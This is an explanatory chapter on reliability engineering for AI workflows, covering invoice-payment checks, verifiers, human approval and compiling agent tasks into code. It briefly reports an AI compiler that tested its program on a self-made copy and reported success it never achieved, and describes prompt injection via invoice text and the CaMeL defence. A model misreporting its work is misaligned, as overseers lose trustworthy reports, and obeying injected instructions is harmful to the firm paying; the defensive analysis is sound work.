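A test result applies only to the model version, tools and mix of tasks that produced it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) defines a reliability certificate so that it lapses when any of these changes. An update can make a model worse at a particular job even if it is better in general. In Li and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4 succeeded in 63% of runs on the car-insurance tasks, while the later GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 47%.

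Retesting on the same cases makes a change easier to detect. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses paired statistical tests for this. In a simple version, the tester runs each case once before the update and once after, then looks only at the cases whose result changed. Suppose 14 cases changed and 12 of them got worse. If the update had made no difference, the chance of 12 or more getting worse would be less than 1%. The old cases can become a poor guide if developers keep adjusting the prompt until those cases pass, so each retest should include some new ones.

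### Trial running beside the existing system

A test set never matches live work exactly. In a trial run, the model receives the same live inputs as the person or program doing the job now, but its output only goes into a log and the existing output still takes effect. A person doing the job shouldn't see the model's output before finishing, because it could influence their answer.

Someone then reviews every case where the two disagree, along with a random sample of those where they agree, since both can make the same mistake. Suppose they disagree on 30 of 1,000 invoices, and the model is wrong on 20 of those. If a check of 200 of the 970 matching invoices finds no errors, then by the rule of three, up to 1.5% of the matching invoices, or about 15, could still be wrong. The model's error rate on the 1,000 invoices is therefore between 2% and about 3.5%.

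Trial runs are harder for agents that act over several steps. If an agent's email is logged instead of sent, nobody replies, so the trial can't show what the agent would have done next. Stored replies from the real conversation don't solve this, because the agent may have asked a different question. A test copy of the firm's systems can provide the data the agent looks up, and the agent should have no permission to change the live systems.

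If the results meet the pass marks, the firm can let the model propose actions for a person to approve, and later let it handle a small share of cases alone. At the approval stage, the firm has to count rejected proposals as errors. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* points out that a clean record based only on approved proposals may reflect the reviewer's care more than the model's reliability.

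The volume of work limits what a trial can establish. An office that handles 20 invoices a day needs 15 working days to collect 300 cases, but 450 to collect the 9,000 needed to establish an error rate of one in 3,000. By then the provider will probably have replaced the model, and the count would have to start again. If errors are expensive enough to require a rate that low, the office can't rely on testing the model alone and needs to check each output.

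## Letting the model propose and a program decide

When errors are too serious to rely on testing alone, a firm can let the model propose each action and have a program check it. This works well for paying suppliers' invoices. Their layouts vary too much for a program with fixed rules to read them reliably, but a program can check most of what must be true before the firm pays.

### From invoice to payment

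Suppose Ashdown Paper emails a firm a PDF invoice, number 2207, for 40 boxes of paper at 18.50 dollars each, two toner cartridges at 65 dollars each and delivery at 30 dollars. The subtotal is 900 dollars, and 10% tax brings the total to 990. The model extracts the supplier's name and tax number, the invoice number, the dates, the line items, the tax and the total. It also suggests which account in the firm's books should bear the cost. It has no access to the payment system. The program then applies its rules:

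| Check | Rule | Example of an error it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Required fields are present, and dates and amounts are valid | A missing invoice number |
| Source | Each extracted value appears in the invoice's text, near the expected label | An invented order number |
| Arithmetic | The lines add up to 900 dollars, and adding the tax gives 990 | A total misread as 940 |
| Supplier | The tax number and bank account match an approved supplier's record | A forged invoice with a new bank account |
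| Duplicates | The firm has no other invoice with this number, or with this amount and date, from the same supplier | A second copy of the invoice |
| Limits | The total is within the purchase order and the spending limit | A bill for 400 boxes instead of 40 |
| Current state | The order is open, the goods have arrived and the invoice is unpaid | A bill for a cancelled order |

The program pays into the bank account listed in the firm's supplier file and uses the account number on the invoice only for comparison. A misread digit or a forged invoice therefore can't redirect the payment, though a forged request to change the supplier file still could.

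If the payment passes every rule, the program shows the change before making it: pay 990 dollars to Ashdown Paper, account ending 4417, on 3 December, and charge it to office supplies. The program should build this preview from the payment record, because a summary written by the model might not match the payment. An approval should cover only that exact record, so any later edit requires a new approval.

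The firm's situation may change between approval and payment. *A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) separates the decision to request an action from its authorisation and execution, and requires deferred actions to be authorised again at the moment of execution. Suppose a budget has 1,500 dollars left and two invoices for 990 dollars each arrive together. If the program checks both before paying either, both pass. To prevent this, it can check the budget and reserve the money in one database transaction.

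The program must also avoid paying twice when a bank's reply goes missing. It sends the payment with an idempotency key, a label that identifies the payment and stays the same on every retry. The key might combine the supplier's number, the invoice number and an instalment number. If the first request went through, the bank recognises the key on the second and returns the original result without paying again. This works only if the bank supports such keys and the program builds the same key on every attempt. A model asked to write the key might produce a different one on the retry.

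Finally, the program logs the original document, the model's version and output, the result of each check, the approver, the key and the bank's reply. It logs rejected proposals too, because the firm needs them to calculate the model's error rate.

### An error that passes every check

Suppose the firm plans to resell the 40 boxes of paper. They belong in its accounts as stock, but the model suggested recording them as office supplies. The supplier, amount and dates are correct, and the entry passes every rule. The firm pays what it owes, but its books understate both its stock and its profit for the month. The false acceptance rate for this kind of error is 1, and more arithmetic checks won't lower it.

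To catch the mistake, the program needs information that isn't on the invoice. The person who ordered the paper knew what it was for and could have recorded the right account on the purchase order. The program could then copy that account, and the model wouldn't have to choose one. For invoices without an order, the program can flag any account that the firm has never used for that supplier, but this catches only unusual choices. A bookkeeper can usually correct a wrong account with a second entry, so checking a sample each month may be enough for invoices of this size.

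Errors can also arise before the model sees the invoice. If the paper copy was scanned, text-recognition software may have read 2207 as 2201. The model copies 2201, and the source check passes because it compares the model's output with the same faulty text. The firm may then pay the invoice a second time under a new key, unless the duplicate check also compares amounts and dates.

### Explicit endorsement

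The rule behind this design predates language models. Sampson, Dietl and colleagues (2011), in *EnerJ*, extended the programming language Java so that programs could save energy by processing some data on less reliable, low-power hardware. A picture can tolerate a few wrong pixels, but a small error in the file's format might make it unreadable. The programmer therefore marks data as approximate, and everything else is precise by default. The compiler, which checks the program before it runs, does not let an approximate value enter a precise variable unless the programmer explicitly endorses it. Applied to the invoice, the rule looks like this:

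```
@Approx int amountRead = ...;
int amountToPay;
amountToPay = amountRead;            // rejected
amountToPay = endorse(amountRead);   // accepted
```

By calling `endorse`, the programmer vouches that the rest of the program can safely use a value, even though it may be wrong. The function does not test the value, so a payment program has to check it first, because endorsing an unchecked value amounts to running the model directly. The explicit call still helps, because a reviewer can search the code for every place where a model's output starts to affect real payments.

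EnerJ also bars approximate values from the conditions that determine which part of a program runs next. An invoice system would make the equivalent mistake if it asked the model whether an invoice is urgent and skipped the duplicate check when the answer was yes. The model's answer never becomes part of the payment, but it determines whether a safeguard applies, so it needs endorsement as much as the amount does. Sampson and colleagues made the restriction stricter than necessary, since it applies even where only approximate data could be affected, but they let programmers override it with an endorsement. They proved that approximate data cannot affect precise data in a core version of the language without endorsements, and each endorsement is an exception to that guarantee.

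*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) describes CaMeL, which applies a similar separation to agents that read untrusted text. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model extracts values from emails and documents but can't call any tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy before each tool call. An invoice containing the words "pay this account instead" might make the second model return a wrong value, but it can't add a payment to the program.

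The protection reduces the number of tasks completed. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of planted instructions, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks, while an agent without the protection completed 84%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the restrictions, because CaMeL's first model can correct its program and try again if the program stops with an error.

### Form and meaning

Many model providers offer constrained output, which makes a reply follow a schema that lists the fields and the kind of value each may hold. As the model generates its reply, the software excludes every token that would break the schema and draws from the rest. If the schema requires the total to be a number, the model can't write "nine hundred and ninety". *Predictable task execution*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, recommends such schemas along with strict limits on what each agent may access.

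A schema controls only the form of the answer, so a total of 940 fits it as well as 990 does. A badly designed schema can also cause errors. If the schema requires a due date and the invoice has none, the model has to supply one, so the schema should also accept "not stated".

*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Arya, Mora and colleagues, 2026) shows that rules can be valid in form and still do the wrong thing. In its experiment, models wrote rules for a simulated robot that had to visit three places on a grid in order while avoiding a moving obstacle. A schema limited the rules to permitted actions, and the software rejected any it could not parse. Even so, the first set of rules from Claude Haiku 5.5 met every requirement on only half of the randomly laid-out grids described in its prompt.

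A program has to compare a value with something outside the model's reply to check its meaning. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for each extracted value in the source document. It assigns the most confidence to an exact match and less to a near match. It also looks for the value beside a label such as "Amount Due", since a number may appear in the document but mean something else. It then checks that line items add up and that the invoice date comes before the due date. The system sends documents with poorly supported values to a person.

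These checks are sensible, but Răduță and colleagues, who work for the software company FlowX.AI, don't measure how many errors the checks catch. In their example of an insurer's claims system, invented values fall from 28% to 8%, but they state that these figures are illustrative. They also claim that the share of errors that get through can be found by multiplying together the shares that each layer misses. This assumes that the layers miss errors independently, but the misread invoice number would get past both the format check and the source check.

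### Whether the checker or the extra attempts help

Researchers have tested this design most thoroughly on planning problems, where a program can check every rule. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024) proposed that a model suggest plans and outside critics check them. *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea by comparing a single answer with up to ten checked attempts. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 3.43% to 40% at planning trips through several cities, from 56.1% to 83.3% at scheduling meetings, and from 8.3% to 23.9% at producing detailed travel itineraries.

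Every accepted plan obeyed the rules that the critics enforced, but for about three-quarters of the itineraries, GPT-4o produced no acceptable plan within ten attempts. In those cases, the system returned no plan instead of a wrong one. That kind of failure is clearly better for payments, but someone still has to do the work.

This comparison added a checker and extra attempts together. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, separated their effects. They tested GPT-4 on 100 problems of each of four kinds: combining four numbers to make 24, colouring a network so that linked points differ, stacking blocks, and stacking blocks with the actions and objects renamed to disguise the task. They used an ordinary program as a sound checker, meaning one that never accepts a wrong answer.

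| Problem | One attempt | Most common of 15 answers | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound checker, up to 15 attempts | Sound checker that also explains the first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 | 5% | 6% | 3% | 28% | 38% |
| Colouring | 16% | 14% | 2% | 40% | 37% |
| Blocks | 40% | 42% | 55% | 68% | 87% |
| Disguised blocks | 4% | 4% | 0% | 9% | 8% |

Making fifteen attempts and choosing the most common answer barely helped. Fifteen attempts with a sound checker raised the success rate on all four kinds of problem, because the checker could identify a right answer even if it appeared only once. Explaining the error made a large difference only on the ordinary block problems. It seemed to help on the number puzzle, but 25 attempts without any explanation did better, at 42%.

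GPT-4 checked its own work poorly mainly because it rejected good answers, including 113 of 118 correct colourings. *Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (2026) reports the opposite problem, with a model accepting its own reasoning too readily. The model judged its reasoning to be sound about ten times as often as an independent checker did, when only the identity of the checker changed. Self-checking made results worse in that study too.

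More recent tests suggest that feedback helps more than the 2024 results implied, at least for some models and tasks. In the robot experiment, the robot could slip sideways on any move, so a single successful run proved little. Arya and colleagues used PRISM, a program that calculates the worst-case probability of meeting each requirement, and accepted only rules that met every requirement. The table shows the share of new grids on which Claude Haiku 5.5's rules passed.

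| Method | Random grids | Grids with a set layout pattern |
|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 76.2% | 43.1% |
| Repeated fresh attempts | 77.0% | 75.0% |
| Repeated attempts with feedback from PRISM | 91.3% | 89.4% |

Both repeated methods had the same limit on attempts. Fresh attempts accounted for most of the gain on patterned grids but almost none on random grids, where nearly all of it came from feedback. PRISM's feedback included the rule responsible, the situation in which it failed and the risk of each possible move, which is far more detail than "wrong, try again". A separate program then improved the best rules with small edits. Without those edits, the pass rate with feedback fell to 85.7% on random grids and 71.8% on patterned ones.

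In long games of Pac-Man, none of the rules passed, though the required limit was very close to the best possible result. A system that acts only on verified rules would have done nothing in those games. PRISM's approval also holds only if its model of the environment is accurate, just as an invoice check is reliable only if the supplier file is correct.

In two other studies, feedback helped in some cases but not others. *Verifier-guided discovery of exact high-order mimetic operators with large language models* (2026) used models to search for formulas for numerical simulation. A checker accepted 55% of the programs when the model could see detailed results from earlier attempts and 16.7% when it could not. After a failure, however, revisions of the failed program passed about as often as new programs (20 of 42 compared with 25 of 55). In *AlgoVeri* (2026), a test of writing code with machine-checked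 proofs, a Gemini model kept improving as it repaired its work, while the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B did better with separate attempts at the same total cost. Developers should therefore test both repair and separate attempts with the model they plan to use.

The checker limits what extra attempts can achieve. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) pooled the attempts of all the systems on the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench V2, a benchmark of command-line tasks. At least one attempt succeeded on 98.9% of the tasks, but only a perfect checker would always select a successful one. Better models don't remove this problem. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) finds that a stronger model's wrong outputs are more likely to pass a fixed check than a weaker model's. A firm that replaces its invoice model should therefore measure the false acceptance rate again, even if the new model makes fewer mistakes.

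*Reliable Before Profitable* (Mao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to office work, using a system that turns written requests into trading strategies. A model proposes each move to the next stage, a guard checks whether the required evidence exists, and the system records the change only if it does. The system succeeded on 88 of 97 tasks, compared with 72 to 82 for the other systems tested. The systems differed in many ways besides the guard, so the result supports the design as a whole but doesn't show how much the guard contributed.

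### How people connect models to actions

Many published designs have weaker controls than the invoice example. *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows* (Tang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) examines 6,003 public templates for n8n, a platform for connecting models, databases and other services with little programming. It checks whether the model's output could lead to an outside action, such as sending a message or updating a database.

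| Path from the model's output to an action | Share of workflows |
|---|---|
| Through program logic | 41.80% |
| Directly | 26.52% |
| Through a person | 2.78% |
| No outside action found | 22.71% |
| No traceable model step | 6.20% |

The first two groups together make up 68.32% of the workflows. The program logic in between doesn't necessarily check the output, since a step that converts the reply into another format or sends it to one of two destinations also counts. Each workflow also received only one label, and a path through a person took priority. A workflow with one approval step could therefore have other paths that bypass it, so a person may approve every action in fewer than 2.78% of workflows.

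The figures describe how people designed these templates and don't measure how often anything went wrong. Many of the templates are tutorials or examples, and firms keep many of their own workflows private. Some direct actions may be harmless, such as posting a summary to the user's own chat channel.

One of the templates tracks invoice payments. It converts an uploaded invoice to text, and a Claude model extracts the fields. Ordinary code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the invoice with a database. Unclear cases go to a person, who can mark the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archive it. This design is more careful than most, but Tang and colleagues point out that its checks catch malformed, duplicate and inconsistent data without establishing that the extracted values match the original invoice.

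### Human approval as a checker

A person who approves payments is also a checker with a false acceptance rate. HSE assumes that plant operators fail to respond correctly to an alarm one time in ten, and inspectors have been found to catch about 60% of spreadsheet errors, which suggests that this rate can be high. A person can still help a great deal if they know something the program doesn't, such as that the paper was for resale. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (2024) questions the value of human checking when the person can't tell whether the answer is right. For example, a manager who never saw the order can confirm little more than that the payment looks normal.

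People approve requests less carefully when they receive many of them, which designers call approval fatigue. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were justified because the alerts were irrelevant, but people who see many irrelevant alerts also learn to dismiss the next one. The growing share of experienced Claude Code users who let every action run without approval may partly reflect the same fatigue, although growing trust could also explain it.

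Rare errors are also harder to notice. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered images resembling baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100 did. When a person reviews the output of an automatic process, they see fewer errors as the model and the program's checks improve, and may become worse at spotting them.

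It therefore makes sense to show people only the cases that are more likely to be wrong or would do more harm if they were. Suppose four of 1,000 invoices are still wrong after the program's checks. A person who spends a minute on each invoice needs almost 17 hours to look for four errors. Now suppose the program selects 50 invoices with new suppliers, unusual accounts or large amounts, and these include three of the errors. The review then takes less than an hour, and 6% of the invoices reviewed are wrong. The fourth error gets through, so a firm should also check a small random sample of the rest.

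AWS recommends a similar division, in which some actions run automatically, some notify a person and some wait for approval, depending on how risky they are and whether they can be undone. AWS also warns that requiring the same approval for everything slows routine work. The design also has to specify what happens when nobody answers an approval request. In one n8n template that Tang and colleagues describe, a request that times out goes to a manager, and the action doesn't proceed without a decision.

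A firm can test its reviewers as it tests a model, by adding invoices with known errors to the queue and counting how many the reviewers approve. The program must mark these invoices so that it can never pay them. If reviewers approve a third of the test invoices, the firm should calculate the remaining error from that figure rather than from the rate its approval policy assumes.

### The cost of writing rules

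One objection to this design is that someone has to write and maintain the rules. Suppose a developer spends 40 hours on invoice checks at 100 dollars an hour, for a total of 4,000 dollars. In the earlier example, a check that caught 90% of errors was worth about 0.86 dollars per invoice when an uncaught error cost 50 dollars, so the work pays for itself after about 4,600 invoices. If an uncaught error costs 5,000 dollars, 45 invoices are enough. A small office with cheap errors may reasonably have a person read each invoice instead, but a firm that pays thousands of suppliers has little reason not to write the rules.

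Models can reduce this work by helping to write the checks. Gundawar and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write critics for their planning problems. They compared these with their existing critics and found that, after small corrections, they worked as well. A firm without existing checks has to test new ones on invoices it knows to be right or wrong, and update them when tax rates, suppliers or spending limits change.

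Another objection is that strict rules block valid actions. Suppose an invoice lists three items at 96 cents each, with 10% tax. A supplier who rounds the tax on each line charges 30 cents in tax, while one who rounds it on the total charges 29. A rule that demands an exact match rejects one of these two legitimate invoices. Published benchmarks contain this kind of mistake too. Gundawar and colleagues had to change the scoring code for meeting schedules because it accepted only one solution to problems that had several.

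A firm can limit the damage by having a person review each item that fails a check, and by recording how often that person finds nothing wrong. If reviewers clear almost every invoice that a rule stops, the rule probably needs changing. In the tax example, allowing a one-cent difference per line would prevent most false alarms and let through only trivial errors. The firm should be slower to relax a rule that guards against a large loss. A supplier's new bank account is usually genuine, but the rare fraudulent one can cost far more than many confirmation calls.

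Some requirements are too vague to write as rules. No program can reliably decide whether a letter to an unhappy supplier has the right tone, and *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* warns that without a sound checker for such tasks, it is easy to overestimate a model. A program can still restrict the recipient to the address on file, block attachments, and prevent the letter from promising more than 990 dollars by requiring the amount to come from a checked field. A person then has to judge only the wording.

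## Having the model write the program once

A model that can write checks can often write the whole program. A developer describes the task, a model writes code for it, and people test and review the code before anyone relies on it. Every later run executes that code. The model may write different code on each attempt, but a mistake at that stage hasn't yet affected any real data.

Suppose a firm adds up its expense claims by department every month. An agent doing this may take different steps each time. If a model writes a script instead, the firm can test the script on last year's claims, whose totals it already knows, and then run it every month.

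Ordinary code does some steps badly, such as reading handwriting, so a program may still need to call a model. Designs differ in how much the model does at run time:

| Model's role at run time | Example | What can vary between runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | A script adds up claims by department | Nothing, given the same input and stored data |
| Narrow steps only | A model reads the amount on a scanned receipt, and code does the rest | The amount |
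| Work inside each step of a fixed sequence | Code takes a complaint through classification, investigation and reply, and a model carries out each step | The content of each step, but not the order |

### Compiled AI

Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Compiled AI*, tested programs that never call a model and programs that call one for narrow steps. Several of them work for XY.AI Labs, a company that builds such systems and so has an interest in the results. In their design, the developer writes a specification, and ready-made templates supply routine parts such as database access. Claude Opus 4.5 writes only the business rules, in functions of 20 to 50 lines. The code then goes through four stages of validation:

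1. **Security.** Scanners look for known weaknesses, such as a way for an outsider to insert database commands.
2. **Syntax.** Other tools check that the code is well formed and handles the right types of data.
3. **Execution.** The code runs on test inputs in an isolated environment.
4. **Accuracy.** A program compares the code's outputs with known right answers.

If the code fails a stage, the model receives the error and writes it again.

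The first test used 400 function-calling tasks, in which the system must turn a written request into the right function call. It completed 384 of them, or 96%. The other 16 programs ran without crashing but gave wrong answers, which the accuracy stage caught. A firm using this design therefore has to collect cases with known answers first. In a separate test, the code-safety check missed five of 20 deliberately vulnerable programs, so the scanners can't replace review.

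The second test used 5,680 invoices, many of them badly scanned, from hundreds of suppliers. One program used only text-matching rules. Another followed a fixed sequence of steps but called the model to extract the fields.

| Method | Key fields correct | Line items correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rules only, no model | 20.3% | 59.7% |
| Fixed program that calls the model to extract fields | 80.0% | 80.4% |
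| One direct call to the model | 80.0% | 74.5% |

The rules did worst on fields such as customer names and amounts, which appear in different places on different invoices. They might do much better on invoices from a single supplier with a fixed layout. Putting the model inside a fixed program didn't improve its reading of key fields, one in five of which were still wrong. Line items improved by about six percentage points, but the program also retried replies in the wrong format, which may explain part of the gain. The program's median time was 2.7 seconds per invoice, compared with 6.3 for the direct call, but slow retries raised its mean to 10.3 seconds.

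One of the paper's examples shows why people should compare generated code with its specification. The program decides whether an insurer should pay for a GLP-1 drug, a treatment for diabetes and obesity. A model extracts four facts from the patient's notes, including body mass index (BMI), and fixed rules make the decision. A patient without diabetes qualifies with a BMI of at least 30 if an earlier treatment has failed. The specification calls for a check that the BMI is between 10 and 100, but the published code checks only the range of a blood-sugar reading. The listing leaves out the extraction step. If that step doesn't check the BMI either, a patient whose BMI of 28.5 is misread as 285 could be wrongly approved.

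### When the program repays its cost

Writing a program uses tokens once, and each later run saves the tokens that a direct call would have used. If writing takes $G$ tokens, and each transaction takes $t_m$ tokens with direct calls and $t_p$ with the program, the two methods break even after

$$n^* = \frac{G}{t_m - t_p}$$

transactions. In the function-calling test, $G$ was 9,600, $t_m$ was 552 and $t_p$ was zero, so the program broke even after about 17 transactions. Over 1,000 transactions, direct calls would use 552,000 tokens, about 57 times as many as the program. If the program still used 200 tokens per transaction, it would break even after about 27.

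This formula leaves out people's time, which usually costs far more than the tokens. Trooskens and colleagues put the cost of direct calls at 21,500 dollars per million transactions, or about two cents each. If a developer spends three hours on the specification and review at 100 dollars an hour, the token savings cover that 300 dollars only after about 14,000 transactions. Avoiding errors can cover it much sooner. If direct calls would cause an uncaught 50-dollar error in 2% of transactions and the program causes none, the program saves another dollar per transaction and breaks even after about 300 transactions.

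### A model inside fixed steps

Some procedures need a model's judgement at nearly every step but still have a required order. *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye et al., Alibaba, 2025) puts that order into code. An expert writes the sequence and its conditions, with a model's help if needed. When the program runs, the code, not the model, determines which step comes next, and it calls a model for bounded jobs such as choosing a restaurant from a list.

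On TravelPlanner, a benchmark of trip-planning requests with many constraints, this system produced a fully valid plan for 35.56% of requests. ATLAS, a system of cooperating agents using the same model, did so for 18.00%. The size of this gap is doubtful because the two systems may have faced different tasks. The paper describes three runs of 1,000 test tasks, which can't produce a rate of 35.56%, but 64 valid plans for the 180 tasks in the benchmark's validation set would.

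A smaller comparison gives better evidence that the code itself helped. Qiu and colleagues gave other agents the same rules as written instructions and tested all the systems on the same 100 tasks. Their system scored 37.2 on average, and ATLAS, the best of the others, scored 24.5. An agent can read a rule against visiting the same restaurant twice and still break it, but the program removes used restaurants from the list before the model chooses.

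Code enforces only the rules written into it. Qiu and colleagues focused on common-sense rules, such as returning to the starting city. Their system broke users' explicit requirements, such as a budget, 336 times, compared with 265 for ATLAS. They expect adding checks for those requirements to close the gap.

Alibaba also uses the design to diagnose software crashes. One procedure saves a copy of a server's memory, which briefly freezes the server. The program blocks this step until the server has stopped handling customers' requests. Staff saw about six premature copies a quarter before this rule and none afterwards.

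A coding agent asked to turn written instructions into a program doesn't always write a good one. In *Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared this approach with ARTIC, their system for compiling instructions into smaller steps. Each step lists the information it may read and the result it must produce, and ordinary code chooses the next step. ARTIC also runs imagined cases through both the original instructions and the compiled version to find where their results differ. The table gives success rates for one model, GLM-4.7-Flash, averaged over 11 procedures with 488 cases in total, and separately for the procedure that assigns patients to care programmes.

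| How the procedure was supplied | Average of 11 procedures | Patient referrals |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 62% | 48% |
| Program written by a coding agent | 73% | 12% |
| Steps compiled by ARTIC | 85% | 88% |

The coding agent's programs often relied on shortcuts such as matching keywords. The programs worked well for simple rules and slightly outperformed ARTIC on some procedures, but failed on the more complicated referrals. ARTIC was also more consistent than the written instructions, getting about 72% of referral cases right in all ten runs, compared with 16%. For the ten procedures other than referrals, compiling cost less than three dollars on average.

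### Programs written from past runs

Many tasks have no written procedure, but an agent may already have done them successfully. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows*, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) gave a model the logs of those successful runs and had it write a program. They tested this on three tasks in simulated phone and music apps: following artists of a given genre, moving an alarm, and deleting songs released before or after a given year.

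The programs succeeded in all 30 test cases, and the original agent succeeded in 29. The programs' median cost per run was 98 times lower. The song program needed no model calls because code could extract the year and the comparison from the request. The alarm program used two calls, to identify which alarm the user meant and whether to move it earlier or later. The test cases had new data but used requests that also appeared in the logs, so the results don't show how the programs would handle an unfamiliar request.

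Programs based on a single log often hard-coded its details. If the user in the log had moved a wake-up alarm earlier, the program might not handle a bedtime alarm or a change to a later time. With one log, the alarm program succeeded in four of ten cases and the song program in two. With three logs, both succeeded in all ten.

Sabouri, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2026), in *FlashScript*, found the same weakness in programs written from one run of an office analytics task. Programs written from both a run and the general form of the request did much better. They were correct on all 120 tasks in each of three trials, made the same tool calls every time, and solved all 108 unseen variants. An agent given written guidance from the same earlier runs was correct in all three trials on 96% of the tasks and used about 70 times as many input tokens.

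A compiler can also refuse to write a program when the logs leave an irreversible step unclear. The compiler in *TraceCompiler* (El Yadouni and Li, 2026) did this for a task involving a music app and a to-do list. For another task, requesting money through a payment app, it cut the number of tool calls from 34 to 11, and its programs passed 15 of 21 held-out runs. When a case needed a branch missing from the logs, the program handed the case off instead of guessing.

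### Testing what the program does

A program can have a valid structure and still not do what the user asked. In *Evaluating LLM Trade-offs for Enterprise Automation*, Wrenn, Raykov and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 29 real requests for IT workflows at IBM, with 2,784 runs in all. When they split the writing into smaller stages, between 74.1% and 97.8% of attempts produced a workflow with a valid structure, depending on the model. A separate model then judged a sample of the valid workflows, and by its majority verdict even the best of the six models satisfied only 55.2% of requests.

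The model with the most valid workflows, gpt-oss-120b, satisfied only 6.9%. It often produced a workflow containing only a comment that the required actions were unavailable. All six models were fairly small or old by late 2026. Newer ones may do better, but their workflows could still be valid more often than they are useful.

Tests also need to be independent of the assumptions built into the program. In an early trial by García-Carrasco and colleagues, the compiler built a copy of the artists it had seen in the logs, ran its program on that copy and reported success, although the program had never run on the real app. Another program made all the correct changes to a user's account but never marked the task as complete. A developer should therefore test a program on the system it will use, or a faithful copy of it, and check the final data there.

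### Moving existing work into code

Programmers at the company Imprint post proposed code changes in a Slack channel for review. In *Building an internal agent*, Will Larson describes wanting a model to mark the posts whose changes were finished. The model read the last ten messages, looked up each change on GitHub and added a "merged" symbol if it judged the change finished. It usually worked, but it sometimes marked unfinished changes. Anyone could remove a wrong symbol, but reviewers skipped marked posts, so those changes went unreviewed.

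Larson's team added the option to run a Python script instead of the model. The script has the same tools and can still call a model when necessary. The team still starts every workflow with a model, then rewrites as scripts those that prove unreliable or slow. Claude Code can almost always convert the prompt into a script in one attempt. This order makes sense when early mistakes do little harm, because the team learns which workflows are worth rewriting.

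*Progressive Crystallization* (Malik, 2026) describes a more formal version in Microsoft's Azure network operations. An agent investigates new kinds of incident. After at least ten successful runs, with at least 90% of them following the same sequence, the system can make the steps fixed and use the model only for narrow jobs such as classification. After 50 more successes and a human review, code can replace the model entirely. Over eight months, the share of incidents handled by code alone rose from zero to about 45%. The agent cost per incident fell by more than 70% while the number of incidents roughly doubled, so total spending fell by about 40%. The study had no comparison group, and falling model prices may explain part of the saving.

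The thresholds are also weaker than they sound, because by the rule of three, 50 runs without a failure are still consistent with an error rate of nearly 6%. The human review and further tests matter as much as the number of successful runs.

The business software company Salesforce has returned some control to scripts in Agentforce, its product for building agents. The Information reported in December 2025 that Salesforce executives were telling customers that Agentforce sometimes worked better when it relied less on language models. Sanjna Parulekar, a marketing executive, said that "we all had more confidence in LLMs a year ago", according to The Decoder's *Salesforce executives signal declining trust in large language models*. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, disputed that the company had lost trust in models. He told Morgan in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence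 in LLMs?* that Salesforce was combining them with fixed processes because 90% consistency was not acceptable in fields such as finance and healthcare.

According to Salesforce's technical guide, a model chose every action in the earlier version, so identical requests could follow different paths. Agent Script, generally available since February 2026, lets developers write some instructions as code and others as prompts. The guide recommends code for any decision that code can express. In its bank-transfer example, the model talks to the customer, but the transfer action is unavailable to the model until code has checked the accounts, amount and limit. The guide is a vendor's account of its own product, and it gives no measurements of how much the scripts reduced errors.

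### Scattered and systematic errors

Moving work into code changes both the number of errors and how they occur. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) distinguishes systematic errors, which share a cause and a fix, from random errors, which have no single cause. It puts text invented by a language model in neither group, because no missing rule or unusual input explains it.

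Suppose a model reads the dates on 10,000 invoices and gets 100 wrong, scattered among many suppliers. Someone who finds one error learns little about where the others are, and running the model again may give the right date without explaining the error. Now suppose a program also gets 100 dates wrong because it reverses the day and month for one supplier. A random check of 50 invoices has about a 40% chance of including an error in either case. But once someone finds one of the program's errors, they can reproduce it, correct one line of code, rerun that supplier's invoices and add the case to the tests.

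The disadvantage is that an error in the program affects every case that triggers it. The program might delay every payment to one supplier or apply the wrong tax rule to every customer. Horizon's repeated false shortfalls show how much harm this can do when an organisation trusts a program and nobody investigates complaints. A firm should therefore introduce a new program on a small share of cases and compare its results across suppliers, customers and types of case, since an overall average can hide a group whose results are always wrong.

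A mistake that a model makes in one run can become systematic if someone turns that run into a rule. In one of Sabouri and colleagues' tasks, the agent had to compare percentage growth but compared totals. Both methods gave the same answer in that case, so the run passed. The guidance written from that run kept the shortcut, and agents that followed the guidance were right 67% of the time, compared with 87% for agents without it. The model that wrote the corresponding program corrected the shortcut during planning.

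Asking a model to write the program again can introduce new errors. García-Carrasco and colleagues compiled each of their three tasks three times from the same logs. The nine programs had between 13 and 20 steps and all passed the tests, but versions for the same task differed. A firm should keep the version it reviewed and treat a regenerated one as a new program. Keeping the exact code also lets an auditor trace a decision to a particular rule.

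### Where the design fails

A program has to be rewritten when its inputs change in ways its code doesn't allow for. At Microsoft, a firmware update changed the format of a command's output and broke a program that read it. The system switched the task back to a version that used a model, then restored the code-only version after a series of successful runs. That worked because the failure was obvious, but a program that reads the wrong column without raising an error could keep doing so for months.

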